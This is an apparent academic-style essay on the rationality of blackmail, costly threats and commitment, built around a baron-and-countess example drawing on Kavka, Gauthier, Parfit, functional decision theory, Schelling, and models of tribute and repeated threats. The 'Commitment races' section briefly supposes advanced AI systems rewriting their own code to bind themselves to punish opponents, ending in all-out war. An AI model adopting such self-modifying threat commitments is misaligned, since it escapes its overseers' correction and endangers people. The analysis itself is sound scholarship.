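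The reasons for forming an intention usually agree with the reasons for carrying it out, but with deterrence they don't. Someone who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating can pledge to do it, but Kavka thinks this amounts only to *trying* to form the intention. To succeed, he has to change himself so that he no longer sees those reasons as conclusive, for instance through re-education. Kavka compares him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. A threatener can hand control of a punishment to a vengeful person or a machine, and on this view he can hand it to his own altered future self in the same way.

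MacIntosh argues in both of his papers that it is rational to change one's preferences so that one wants to retaliate, and that retaliating is then rational by ordinary standards because it serves what one now wants. If the baron could make himself care more about punishing the countess than about avoiding a scandal, he would reveal the affair without any inconsistency. But changing what he wants changes the payoffs of his later choice, so it counts as a commitment and doesn't support the claim that he can do without one.

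David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sided with Kavka against Gauthier's early theory. Gauthier had said that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, so he could judge the first right and the second wrong without contradicting himself. He conceded that the right act might cause the wrong one if deterrence failed, but he thought this was a sad fact about certain situations rather than a defect in a theory of rationality, as Step 2 has it.

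In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) tried to show that it can be irrational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. In his example, you and I are on a desert island, and each of us can see how the other is disposed to act. You want to enslave me by threatening to explode a bomb that would kill us both, so I make myself into someone who ignores threats, which is my best hope of staying free. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us up unless I give you a coconut. If I ignore this threat, as I am now disposed to do, we will both die. Parfit thinks it would be plainly irrational for me to refuse you the coconut.

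Gauthier once accepted that refusing would be rational, but later held that an agent need not stick to a disposition that has made his life worse. Parfit replied by supposing that the same disposition had earlier saved my life. The disposition has then been good for me on the whole, so even Gauthier's revised view implies that I should let you kill me. This also counts against Gauthier's appeal to policies. A baron who has already collected from twelve victims will keep that money whatever he does about the thirteenth, so it is hard to see why the money should give him a reason to lose 100 now. If revealing the affair would help him secure future payments, he does have a reason to reveal it, but causal decision theory gives him the same reason.

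Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's first argument for his theory. Gauthier started from the standard view that a rational act is one that can be expected to be best for the agent. Since people would do better if they believed Gauthier's theory, the standard view implies that they should adopt it, and he concluded that his theory was true. Kagan pointed out that the two theories conflict, so if the standard view is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard view is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. Gauthier later argued for his theory directly, but any defence of step 2 that rests only on the rewards of believing it is open to the same objection.

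### Binding as something rational agents need

In his remark, Yudkowsky treats the need for binding as a sign of imperfect rationality. Schwarz takes nearly the opposite view in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He cites a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who concluded that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves, and he says he is somewhat sympathetic to that conclusion. He argues that binding is useful because the agent would otherwise rationally make a different choice later. Somebody who has bound himself to take one box in Newcomb's problem will do so without deciding to, executing the plan like an automaton.

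Schwarz and Yudkowsky can agree about what an ideal agent would do if he had a chance to bind himself in advance, but they disagree about an agent who never had the chance or never thought of it. One could try to avoid the disputed case by binding oneself now to do well in every situation of this kind, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends for Newcomb's problem. Schwarz objects that we can't tell which disposition would do better without knowing what situations we will meet.

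His example is a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The demon again offers a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you can take both boxes or only the closed one. This time she has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she thinks you would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Any sensible person takes both boxes here. People with the disposition that functional decision theory recommends in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who follow causal decision theory leave with $1,001,000. A commenter replied that situations resembling the original problem are common, because people often decide whether to trust us by judging our character, while vengeful demons are rare. That seems a fair point about which disposition to cultivate, though it also means that the answer depends on the world the agent lives in.

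The baron faces this difficulty even without a demon. On average, he gains 4.5 by threatening a countess who refuses 5 per cent of the time, but loses 12 by threatening one who refuses 20 per cent of the time. If he doesn't know in advance which of them he will meet, the policy he would have wanted to bind himself to depends on how likely he thought each was and on how far back we imagine him choosing. Step 2 doesn't determine what he should do until we specify both.

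None of this refutes step 2 outright. Schwarz calls some recommendations of functional decision theory "insane", including its advice that a blackmail victim should refuse even a trivial payment, but he admits that neither side can prove its judgment of that case from neutral premises. Both sides agree that the baron was better off beforehand being someone who would reveal, and that after the refusal he is better off staying silent, but they apply the word "rational" to different things. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who thinks a rational baron should accept −100 for no further benefit. Gauthier, who had worked on the problem longer than almost anyone, gave up that view for isolated threats.

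### Costly threats without a device

In Yudkowsky's "land of no precommitments", where the baron cannot bind himself, the countess can safely refuse only if he chooses each act by its consequences. If step 2 is true and the baron is rational, he will reveal the affair after a refusal because his policy requires it, without any device to force him. A countess who knows this will pay, just as she did when he had bound himself.

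| How the baron decides | What he does after a refusal | Can he make a costly threat without a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Stays silent | No |
| Gauthier's 1984 theory | Reveals, if the threat was worth making | Yes |
| Gauthier's 1994 theory | Stays silent, unless a wider policy covers the loss | Only as part of such a policy |
| Policy-based theories | Reveals, if that was part of the best policy | Yes |

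Threats that would harm the threatener to carry out can therefore be credible without precommitment. Step 2 and Yudkowsky's remark together imply that every rational agent can make such threats, including those who could never have found a reliable accomplice or a doomsday machine. The victim may have a policy of her own, and the blackmailer's best policy then depends on hers. But a definition of blackmail can't assume that a rational blackmailer without a precommitment device is bluffing.

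### Making the disposition known

The baron gains nothing from being willing to carry out his threat unless the countess expects him to. Kavka observes that deterrence depends only on what the other side believes about the punishment. If a bluff would convince her, the baron doesn't need to be willing, and if nothing would convince her, his willingness can only cost him money. The philosophers' examples mostly avoid this problem by assumption. Gauthier's farmer, for instance, is a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. Parfit notes that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat, and that Gauthier had to claim that people are too "translucent" to do this reliably.

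Suppose the countess knows that one baron in twenty would carry out a costly threat, but can't tell which. She puts the chance of exposure after a refusal at 5 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent at which paying becomes worthwhile, so she refuses. If she is dealing with that one baron, he reveals the affair and loses 100. If one baron in five were like him, she would pay, but she would also pay the four who were bluffing. An individual baron therefore earns nothing extra by being the kind who carries out his threats unless she can tell him apart from the others.

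A commitment device can help him with this even if he doesn't need it to control his own later choice. The countess can't easily inspect the baron's decision theory, but she can talk to the agent who holds the proof. Step 3 leaves out this use of binding. A rational agent who always did what he would have wanted to bind himself to do could still gain by binding himself whenever the other party didn't already know what kind of agent he was.

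## Threats between agents that can predict each other

A commitment device helps the baron partly by showing the countess what he will do. If she could predict him perfectly, he might not need one. *The Blackmail Equation* explores this possibility by treating the two as computer programs that have exchanged source code. Armstrong wrote it in 2010, after Yudkowsky presented the idea at a workshop.

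### The baron's algorithm

Perfect prediction seems to lead to an infinite regress, because what the countess will do depends on what she expects of the baron, which depends on what he expects of her. Armstrong's baron avoids this by considering his four tactics (not-a-word, blabbermouth, anti-blackmail and blackmail) one at a time. For each, he supposes that the countess already knows he will follow it, and works out her best reply.

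Armstrong wrote this out as two short programs. The countess's program may be given the baron's tactic at the start. If it isn't, it runs the baron's program to find his tactic. In either case, it then treats the tactic as fixed and chooses whichever of paying and refusing is better for her. The baron's program first checks that hers works this way. It then runs her program four times, supplying a different tactic each time, and picks the tactic that earns him the most. Because his program always supplies a tactic, hers never has to run his during these tests, so the calculation ends.

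With the payoffs used so far, the four tests give the same results as when he could commit to a rule, so he chooses blackmail. When she runs his program, she gets the answer "blackmail" and pays, even though he has not hired an agent or given up any options.

This result depends on giving the two players different roles. The baron chooses a response to each of the countess's acts, while she only chooses an act. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this arrangement to a 1971 book by Howard, who studied "metagames" in which only one player at a time can make his choice depend on the other's. More importantly, the countess treats the baron's tactic as fixed, and he chooses it knowing this. Yudkowsky called this position a "superior epistemic vantage".

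Armstrong argues that two agents cannot hold this position over each other. Each would have to treat the other's choice as fixed while trying to influence it. But a third party could hold it over the baron. The countess's brother, an archduke, might resolve to shoot the baron if he uses the blackmail or blabbermouth tactic. If the baron takes the archduke's resolve as fixed, he keeps quiet.

The word "epistemic" is a little misleading, because the countess doesn't know less than the baron. One commenter asked whether she had less computing power, and another objected that the baron's advantage looked instrumental rather than epistemic. The second commenter seems right. Her program predicts the baron's perfectly, and she loses because of how it responds to the prediction.

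### A countess who always refuses

Now replace the countess's program with one that refuses whatever the baron does, and let him compare his four tactics again.

| The baron's tactic | Result if she makes her best reply | Result if she always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Not-a-word | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | (−100, −100) | (−100, −100) |
| Anti-blackmail | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blackmail | (10, −10) | (−100, −100) |

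Only the last row has changed, but blackmail is now one of his worst tactics. The most he can get is 0, from not-a-word or anti-blackmail, and under either he stays silent when she refuses. She gets 0 instead of −10.

Yudkowsky argued in the comments that a countess who follows Armstrong's program can be blackmailed, but nothing forces her to follow it, and she could just decide not to pay. He thought the most likely solution was for agents to "respond to offers, not to threats". One reply pointed out that nobody had a decision algorithm that reliably did this. Writing one would require defining how a threat differs from an offer, and Armstrong was still looking for that definition in 2013.

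The baron wins if she takes his policy as given, and vice versa. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies this kind of contest when players make irrevocable commitments in a fixed order, and each commitment can depend on the contents of the others. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibria unchanged.

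The baron's game is not resilient. If he commits first, he gets 10 and she gets −10, but if she commits first, they both get 0. Landis and Schwartzbach also give a procedure for finding which outcomes the first player can bring about. In the baron's game, these are all the outcomes except the one in which she pays and he reveals the affair anyway, because she would never accept −110 when refusing leaves her with −100 at worst.

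Their main example is the secret letter in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter contains an order to retaliate. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and bring on an attack, or forbid it and leave Britain without a deterrent. A prime minister who had committed first could have made the same kind of threat against the enemy.

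The problem also arises with smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, where anyone can read them. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. One was resilient, but in the other the seller could use a commitment to make the buyer falsely dispute delivery and so lose a deposit.

### Whether "first" means anything

The baron and countess in Armstrong's model are programs written before the game begins, so they don't take turns to commit. The order in which the programs were written shouldn't matter. Commenters on *The Blackmail Equation* argued about this at length.

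One of them argued that "who precommits first wins", since the countess gains nothing by vowing never to pay once the baron has committed himself. Another replied that there is no "first", because an agent's source code determines from the start what it will do. On this view, an agent can reveal its strategy but cannot change it, so "making a precommitment" really means sending a believable signal.

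A third commenter, FAWS, said the important thing is when each party learns about the other's commitment. Asked whether it would make a difference if a coin that decided his fate had been tossed a thousand years ago, he said no, because only when he learned of it mattered.

FAWS's answer keeps what is right in both of the other positions. The date on which someone wrote a program is irrelevant, but one of two fixed programs can still count as "first" if the other's choice depends on it. We can ask whether the baron's program would have chosen another tactic if the countess's had been different, and whether hers would have chosen another act if his had been different. In Armstrong's model, her act depends on his tactic. When she always refuses and he looks for his best reply, his tactic depends on her program.

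If each program has to predict the other's choice before making its own, they may never reach an answer. The baron's program runs the countess's to see whether she will pay, hers runs his to see whether he will reveal the affair, and this repeats endlessly. Armstrong admits that his programs can get stuck like this against opponents they were not written for. He first used such loops to explain why two agents can't both hold the superior vantage, but withdrew the argument because only naive algorithms have this problem.

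Researchers have found ways for programs to condition on each other without looping. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews several, beginning with Tennenholtz's 2004 work on programs that cooperate after checking that their code matches. Later programs cooperate when they can prove that the other will do the same. These methods work well when both sides want the same outcome and distrust is the only obstacle. They help the baron and countess less, because those two disagree about which outcome to aim for. The review also cites a 2023 finding by Kovarik and colleagues that letting agents simulate each other can leave them worse off, because it makes new threats possible.

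Yudkowsky remarked that if the baron gets stuck in a loop, that isn't really the countess's problem. She can refuse without predicting him, so her program always finishes. A baron's program also always finishes if he resolves to reveal the affair unless she pays, without first checking how she will respond. If these two meet, she refuses, he reveals the affair, and both get −100.

### What functional decision theory tells the victim

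Functional decision theory is the best-known attempt to show that refusing is rational. An agent following it considers what would have happened if the theory had recommended a different choice. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the theory with an agent called Fiona.

One example resembles blackmail but contains no threat. Fiona hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether it is true writes to ask for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. Fiona refuses, because her policy affects when she gets letters but not whether she has termites. An agent who follows causal decision theory also refuses, because paying now can't remove termites.

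Causal and functional decision theory disagree about the countess's case because paying would prevent the scandal. Under causal decision theory, she should pay 10 to avoid losing 100 once a credible threat has arrived. Under functional decision theory, she should consider what the baron would have predicted. He threatens her if her decision procedure leads her to pay, and probably leaves her alone if it leads her to refuse.

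*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Fallenstein, reaches the same conclusion by considering how to design an agent. In their example, a blackmailer has released a virus. A designer whose agent might face such blackmail would do better to build one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should choose as its designer would, and so refuse even after it sees that the virus is out.

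Refusing can be the better policy even if the baron's predictions are imperfect. Suppose he threatens every countess he predicts will pay, and mistakes a refuser for a payer 5 per cent of the time. A countess who always pays loses 10, while one who always refuses loses 5 on average (0.05 × 100). Refusing is better as long as he makes this mistake less than 10 per cent of the time.

Schwarz's objection concerns the unlucky 5 per cent. In his version, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and asks for only one dollar. The victim is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so he has no future blackmailers to discourage. Under functional decision theory, he should still refuse and accept ruin, because people who refuse are less likely to receive threats. Schwarz thinks this is beside the point because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who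 has already received a threat.

Whether people who refuse to pay blackmail do better than those who pay depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do far better. If we also count people who never received one, those who would refuse may do better. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should care about the wider comparison, but he doesn't think it settles what a victim should do after receiving a threat.

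He also thinks the engineer could instead change what the agent wants. Suppose the countess is so proud that giving in would lower her payoff by another 95. Paying would then leave her with −105 and refusing with −100, so she refuses even under causal decision theory. A baron who knows this won't threaten her. She gets the protection of a refusal policy without choosing an option she thinks is worse, though if he threatens her by mistake, the scandal still follows.

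The threatened countess is in much the same position as the baron after a refusal. Her policy of refusing to pay was supposed to prevent the threat, just as his policy of exposing her was supposed to prevent the refusal. Once either policy has failed, following it only adds to the damage. Anyone who thinks that he should then stay silent has the same reason to think that she should pay. She faces this choice, however, only if his threat is credible.

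However, functional decision theory doesn't require her to refuse every blackmailer. The argument for refusing depends on the baron having based his threat on a prediction of what she would do. If he would have threatened her whatever her decision procedure recommended, refusing would deter nobody and leave her 90 worse off than paying, so even Fiona should pay. The baron therefore has a reason to settle on his threat without predicting what she would do.

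### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what can happen when both sides reason like this. He calls agents who choose only by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they are worried about their reputation. Each agent therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to.

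Kokotajlo uses "before" to mean earlier in an agent's own sequence of thoughts, not earlier by the clock. Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, and gives way to whatever commitments it has discovered by the time it chooses. An agent that stops to think about its opponent may discover a threat it would have been better off not knowing about. Both would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has an incentive to commit while it still knows little.

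Kokotajlo worries mainly about advanced AI systems, which might be able to commit themselves by changing their own code. In his example, two such systems that know nothing about each other each resolve to punish bullies severely. Both count any demand above a certain standard of fairness as bullying, but their standards differ slightly. They meet years later and end up in all-out war, although both only meant to resist exploitation.

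*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a remedy for superintelligent AI systems. Each side would avoid predicting the other until it had made a moderate commitment, which would include penalties that grow with the size of any clash. If two parties dividing a pie both demanded 51 per cent, for example, they would destroy a little of each other's share and end up with 47 per cent each, instead of losing everything.

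Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An opponent might turn himself into a "rock with an ultimatum", unable to respond to anything. If he did this without considering how you would react, the prospect of your refusal couldn't have discouraged him, so you might as well make an exception and give in. But if everyone makes that exception, agents benefit from issuing ultimatums without thinking, and the race begins again.

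A commenter had already argued that refusing a rock is meant to deter the earlier decision to become one. If people often used this trick, others would start to suspect every rock and refuse it. In 2010, the first commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* had suggested a similar rule, under which the victim gives in only to blackmailers who would have threatened even a committed refuser, and only if nobody deliberately made them that way. This rule removes the reward for deliberately becoming a rock. But to apply it, the countess needs to know how the baron became so stubborn, and she can't learn that from his present policy alone.

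Agents who always follow the best policy might not avoid the race, even though they never need to rush to bind themselves. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), accepts that such agents could avoid careless commitments, such as those made before they had thought of an obvious compromise. But they would still have a reason to ignore each other's demands, because paying attention to a demand gives the other side a reason to make it. DiGiovanni compares two agents who do this to drivers playing Chicken, who head straight for each other and must decide simultaneously whether to swerve. Each driver holds his course if he is confident enough that the other will give way.

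The countess is in a weaker position than a driver in Chicken, who gains by holding his course whenever the other driver swerves. If the baron chooses his tactic without looking at her policy, a policy of refusal never gains her anything. Either he makes no threat and her policy makes no difference, or he makes one and refusing leaves her 90 worse off than giving in. Only his general expectation about victims restrains such a baron. He expects to gain by threatening as long as he thinks fewer than one in eleven will refuse, and a single countess can do little to change that expectation.

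### Programs that can renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that two programs can clash even when each can read the other's code. In its example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, while slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each of them, and failing to agree is worth nothing.

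Each person suspects that the other's assistant will probably demand its own favourite slot but give way to a program that never does. The best reply to such an assistant is a program that always insists on one's own slot, so both people submit one and they don't meet. The programs could have read each other, but neither had instructions to use what it read.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest adding a second stage. Each program keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, they look for an outcome that is better for both players. In the example, the assistants could switch to slot 3. In a more elaborate version, each program lists all the outcomes it would accept. If the players are certain that nobody will punish them for renegotiating, and a few other conditions hold, each can do at least as well as in their least favourite efficient outcome.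 An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse.

The baron's game has two efficient outcomes, (10, −10) and (0, 0). The guarantee would therefore ensure that he gets at least 0 and she loses at most 10. That would rule out the scandal, but it would not protect her money. It could even encourage the baron to threaten her. Without the guarantee, her policy of refusal deters him because he would lose 100 in a clash, but with it he would lose nothing.

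DiGiovanni raises a related problem with another procedure for making clashes less dangerous. An agent may refuse to take part because it expects the other side to demand more when the danger is lower. The other side could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure. The baron, for example, would have to prove whether he would have threatened the countess if renegotiation had been impossible.

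A countess who can read the baron's policy needs no other proof that he will follow it, so to that extent prediction can replace his commitment device. But the question of who is first then becomes one of whose policy depends on whose. If neither looks at the other's policy, the outcome depends on what each happened to expect. Suppose the countess thinks 95 in every 100 blackmailers would read her policy and leave a refuser alone, so she adopts a policy of refusal and expects to lose 5 on average instead of 10. The baron never reads her policy. He thinks only 5 in every 100 victims refuse, so he expects to gain 4.5 on average by threatening her. Both choices are sensible given those beliefs, but the baron and the countess each end up with −100.

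## Extracting payment when nobody can bind themselves

Suppose now that the baron has no commitment device, the countess can't read his policy, and both choose each act by its consequences. If they meet only once, he gets nothing. But blackmail can go on for years, and a threatener who expects more money next month has a reason not to carry out the threat this month. Shavell and Spier modeled ongoing threats like this, in which neither side can commit to anything.

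### A threat that stays open

In each period of the model, the victim decides how much to pay, if anything. The threatener then either carries out the threat or waits. If he carries it out, the victim loses *l*, the threatener receives *b*, and the game ends, because he can't carry out the same threat twice. If he waits, the same choices repeat in the next period. When *b* is negative, carrying out the threat would hurt him, as in the baron's case. When *b* is positive, he would benefit from carrying it out, so he is giving what Schelling called a warning.

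*Schelling on bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, works through the model with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 next period. If δ is 0.9, a payment of 10 next period is worth 9 today. A payment of *p* every period forever, starting today, is worth *p* + δ*p* + δ²*p* + … = *p*/(1 − δ), or 10*p* when δ is 0.9.

If *b* is negative, the threatener can't extract any payment. Whatever the victim has just paid, carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and end the game, so it couldn't bring him later payments. He can avoid that loss by waiting for ever, so he never acts, and the victim, who knows this, never pays. This holds however long the game lasts, so giving the original baron more time to collect would not help him.

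If *b* is positive and both sides know which period is the last, the threatener still extracts nothing, but this time the victim suffers the harm. In the last period he will act even if she has paid, because he keeps the payment either way and gains *b* by acting, so she pays nothing. In the period before, waiting would only let him collect *b* later, when it is worth less to him, so he acts then instead. She foresees this and pays nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so he carries out the threat at the first opportunity.

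This outcome is wasteful. Suppose that *b* is 10 and *l* is 100. If the victim could buy permanent silence for 50, she would be 50 better off than if he acted, and he would be 40 better off. But he can't sell permanent silence, because after taking the 50 he would still gain 10 by acting.

If there is no known last period, the victim may be able to hold off the threat with a stream of payments. The game doesn't have to go on forever, as long as there is always some chance of another period, which δ can include. The threatener now has something to lose by acting, because the victim has no reason to keep paying once the threat has been carried out.

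### How large the payments can be

With the same values for *b* and *l* and a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the victim pays *p* each period. The threatener keeps each payment whatever he does next. He can act now and get 10, or wait for the payments that begin next period, which are worth 0.9 × 10*p*, or 9*p*. He waits only if 9*p* is at least 10, so the smallest payment that restrains him is about 1.11.

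The victim compares the cost of paying for ever, 10*p*, with an immediate loss of 100. She is willing to pay up to 10 per period. In symbols, the payments must satisfy

(1 − δ)*b*/δ ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − δ)*l*.

Some payment satisfies both conditions whenever *b* is no more than δ*l*. In this example, two very impatient sides, with a discount factor as low as 0.1, could still sustain a stream of payments.

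The upper limit assumes that the threatener would act at once if the victim paid too little. He would do so if he took the underpayment as a sign that she would never pay again, because waiting would then gain him nothing. She has no reason to resume paying if she expects him to act regardless. Each expectation justifies the other, so the punishment is credible and the arrangement is subgame perfect, even though nobody has committed to anything.

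The lecture slides give a lower limit of (1 − δ)*b*, which is 1 in this example, because they compare *b* with the value of the whole stream of payments, including the one due today. But a threatener who has just received 1 can expect future payments worth only 9, so he would keep the money and act, for a total of 11. Shavell and Spier assume that the threatener cannot commit to hold back after a payment, so the limit under their assumptions is 1.11. The limit would be 1 if he had to decide in each period before the money arrived. A victim who refused would then be safe until the next period, and the most she would pay would fall from 10 to 9.

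At the lower limit of 1.11 per payment, the stream is worth 11.11 to the threatener at the outset, exactly one payment more than he could get by acting straight away. Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, finds something similar in another model of a blackmailer who cannot promise not to come back for more. The blackmailer earns what Leppämäki calls a "blackmail premium", which compensates him for not taking the victim's money and then revealing the information anyway.

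Regular payments can also solve the assurance dilemma that the newspaper's offer created. Selling the story would net the baron 50 and cost the countess 100. If the newspaper's offer stays open and the discount factor is 0.9, she can keep him quiet with a monthly payment of between 5.56 and 10. He stays silent each month to collect the next payment, so he doesn't have to be a man of his word, as he did under Gauthier's revised theory.

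### Who gains from the stream

In the example, any payment between 1.11 and 10 can occur in equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium with no payment, in which the threatener acts immediately. The model therefore doesn't determine how the two sides divide the 90 they save by avoiding the harm, which depends on what each expects of the other.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, model a weak country that pays a strong one not to start a war. (Michael Schwarz is an economist, not the philosopher who criticised functional decision theory.) When time runs continuously and the weak country can change its payments only smoothly, the only equilibrium is the one worst for the aggressor, who gets no more than it could have gained by going to war at the start.

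Suppose the weak country has been paying much more than the minimum needed to prevent a war, and begins to pay slightly less. The aggressor still receives more than it would gain from a war, so attacking yet would be foolish. Even if it expects the payments to fall to zero, it does better to keep collecting until they reach the minimum. The weak country can therefore safely reduce them to that level. Schwarz and Sonin compare the aggressor to a manager whose only sanction is to fire a worker. The worker needs to work only hard enough that the manager is indifferent between firing and keeping him.

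Schwarz and Sonin offer some history in support of regular payments. Some medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual contributions, and the Mongols held much of their empire with fairly small forces that collected modest, regular tribute. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, since a city that earns its income year by year may have no other way to pay. A single large payment could work if it made an attack less attractive. According to a legend they mention, the Romans gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which left him with less reason to conquer Rome.

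More often, paying an aggressor makes it stronger. In a numerical example from Schwarz and Sonin, war would bring the aggressor 1 per period if it received no tribute, and more as the tribute grew, but never more than 2. The payments needed to keep the peace rise over time but level off at about 1.62. If both sides value each extra unit of wealth equally, they can always find a stream of payments that avoids war.

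Tribute may fail to prevent war if losses hurt more as a country grows poorer. In another of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, a war would always bring the aggressor 2 more per period than it was already receiving. The tribute would therefore have to rise forever, and the later payments would be so painful that the weak country would rather fight at once. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that this is why rulers facing a revolution may refuse even small concessions. A blackmail victim faces the same danger if each payment gives the blackmailer fresh evidence to use against her.

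None of this helps a threatener who, like the original baron, would lose by acting.

### Making a large threat smaller

Schelling had already described two ways of making such a threat less drastic. One is to break it into a series of small threats. He recommended this because the threatener loses little by carrying out the first few, and doing so shows that he means the rest. Even the first punishment is believable, because it has an obvious purpose "as a 'lesson'". A government that threatens to end all aid to a poor country may not convince anyone, since cutting off the aid would hurt both sides so badly. A threat to cut the aid slightly after each small misuse of funds is more convincing. Schelling also noted that landlords find it easier to remove tenants by shutting off the utilities than by threatening forcible eviction.

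This method requires that both the forbidden act and the punishment come in steps. Schelling suggested stopping a man from kicking a dog by threatening him with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Victims can also proceed in steps. If the threatener can only impose a large punishment, the victim can defy him a little at a time, so that no single act is serious enough to trigger it.

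The baron can't easily reveal a tenth of an affair, but he can create a one-in-ten *chance* of revealing it, which was Schelling's other method. Someone who wants tear gas but has only a grenade can threaten a suitable probability that the grenade will explode. Schelling called this a fractional threat and showed that it is most useful when the threat might fail by accident. Suppose the countess refuses by mistake 20 per cent of the time. If the baron commits himself to certain exposure, he loses 12 on average. If he commits himself to an 11 per cent chance of exposure, which is just enough to make paying worth her while, he gains 5.8 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.11 × 100).

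A fractional threat reduces the baron's expected loss if the countess refuses, but it still needs a commitment. Once she has refused, running the lottery gives him an 11 per cent chance of losing 100. He would lose 11 on average and gain nothing, so he would rather not run it.

Schelling came closer to giving a reason with the example of a driver whose hitchhiker pulls out a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He can make this threat only by starting to carry it out, because the hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the car speeds up. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it. The driver can use the threat only because some speeds carry a risk of death without making it certain.

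Schelling developed this idea in a chapter on "the threat that leaves something to chance". Saying only that you *might* retaliate is usually a mistake, because it admits that you are still free not to. The threat works better if the threatener doesn't fully control the outcome and can honestly say "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." Schelling thought that a limited war between nuclear powers makes this kind of threat. Neither side would choose to destroy the other over a small piece of territory, but fighting over it makes a larger war more likely through panic, false alarms and misunderstandings. If one side creates a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that both will survive.

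Threats of this kind can also work after the victim has defied them once. Defying a bluffer makes his next threat less frightening, but surviving one round of Russian roulette gives no reason to think the next will be safer. Schelling preferred that the threatener create the risk by an irreversible act, so that only the other side could end it, and warned that the two sides might otherwise end up in a contest of nerves. But such an act is a form of commitment, and without commitment the baron needs a reason to run even a small risk after the countess has refused.

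### Schwarz and Sonin's warning shots

In the second half of their paper, Schwarz and Sonin show that later payments can provide the reason. They change the model so that a war would hurt both countries, and they let the aggressor take a visible action that starts a war with a fixed probability of less than 1. They compare this to a gangster who shoots over someone's head or at his feet. The game ends if war follows; otherwise, the two countries are back where they were.

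In the equilibrium they construct, the aggressor leaves the victim alone as long as the payments continue. If the victim stops paying, the aggressor takes the risky action and repeats it at short intervals until the payments resume. If the aggressor ever lets a missed payment go unpunished, the victim never pays again.

The aggressor would rather not take the risk, but doing nothing would cost it all future payments. Let *r* be the probability that a single shot sets off the disaster, *c* what the disaster would cost the threatener, and *V* the value to him of the payments that will resume if it doesn't happen. He is willing to fire when

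(1 − *r*)*V* ≥ *rc*.

If *r* is 1 per cent and *c* is 100, he loses 1 on average by firing, so firing is worthwhile if it restores payments worth more than 1.

The baron can warn the countess by dropping a hint to a court gossip. Suppose each hint has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the affair, which would cost them 100 each, and that he can drop one hint per period after seeing whether she has paid. The discount factor is 0.9, as before. If she has refused, a hint costs him 1 on average and has a 99 per cent chance of restoring payments worth 9*p*, so he drops it if *p* is at least 0.11. The countess saves *p* by refusing for one period, but the hint costs her 1 on average. Refusing is slightly more attractive than this suggests because she would also save the later payments if the scandal broke, so she pays as long as *p* is no more than 0.92.

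The same calculation for riskier hints gives the following limits.

| Chance that a hint exposes the affair | Smallest payment for which he would drop it | Largest payment she would make to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 5.26 |
| 30% | 4.76 | 8.11 |
| 50% | 11.11 | 9.09 |
| 100% | none is large enough | 10.00 |

A riskier hint frightens the countess more, so she will pay more to prevent it, but the baron also needs larger payments to be willing to drop it. Above a risk of about 44 per cent, no payment satisfies both of them. The bottom row is Shavell and Spier's case, in which the baron's only option is to reveal everything. He can't collect afterwards, so no promised payment can give him a reason to reveal it.

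With a 1 per cent hint in each period, the baron can extract a stream worth at most 9.2, although the scandal would cost the countess 100. If he could respond to a missed payment a hundred times as quickly, refusing once would gain her little time, and the limit would rise to about 91. In Schwarz and Sonin's model the aggressor can act at any moment, so it can demand any rate of payment below what the disaster would cost the victim, provided that each act carries a small enough risk of causing the disaster. This reverses their earlier result, in which an aggressor that could only choose between war and peace got no more than a war was worth to it.

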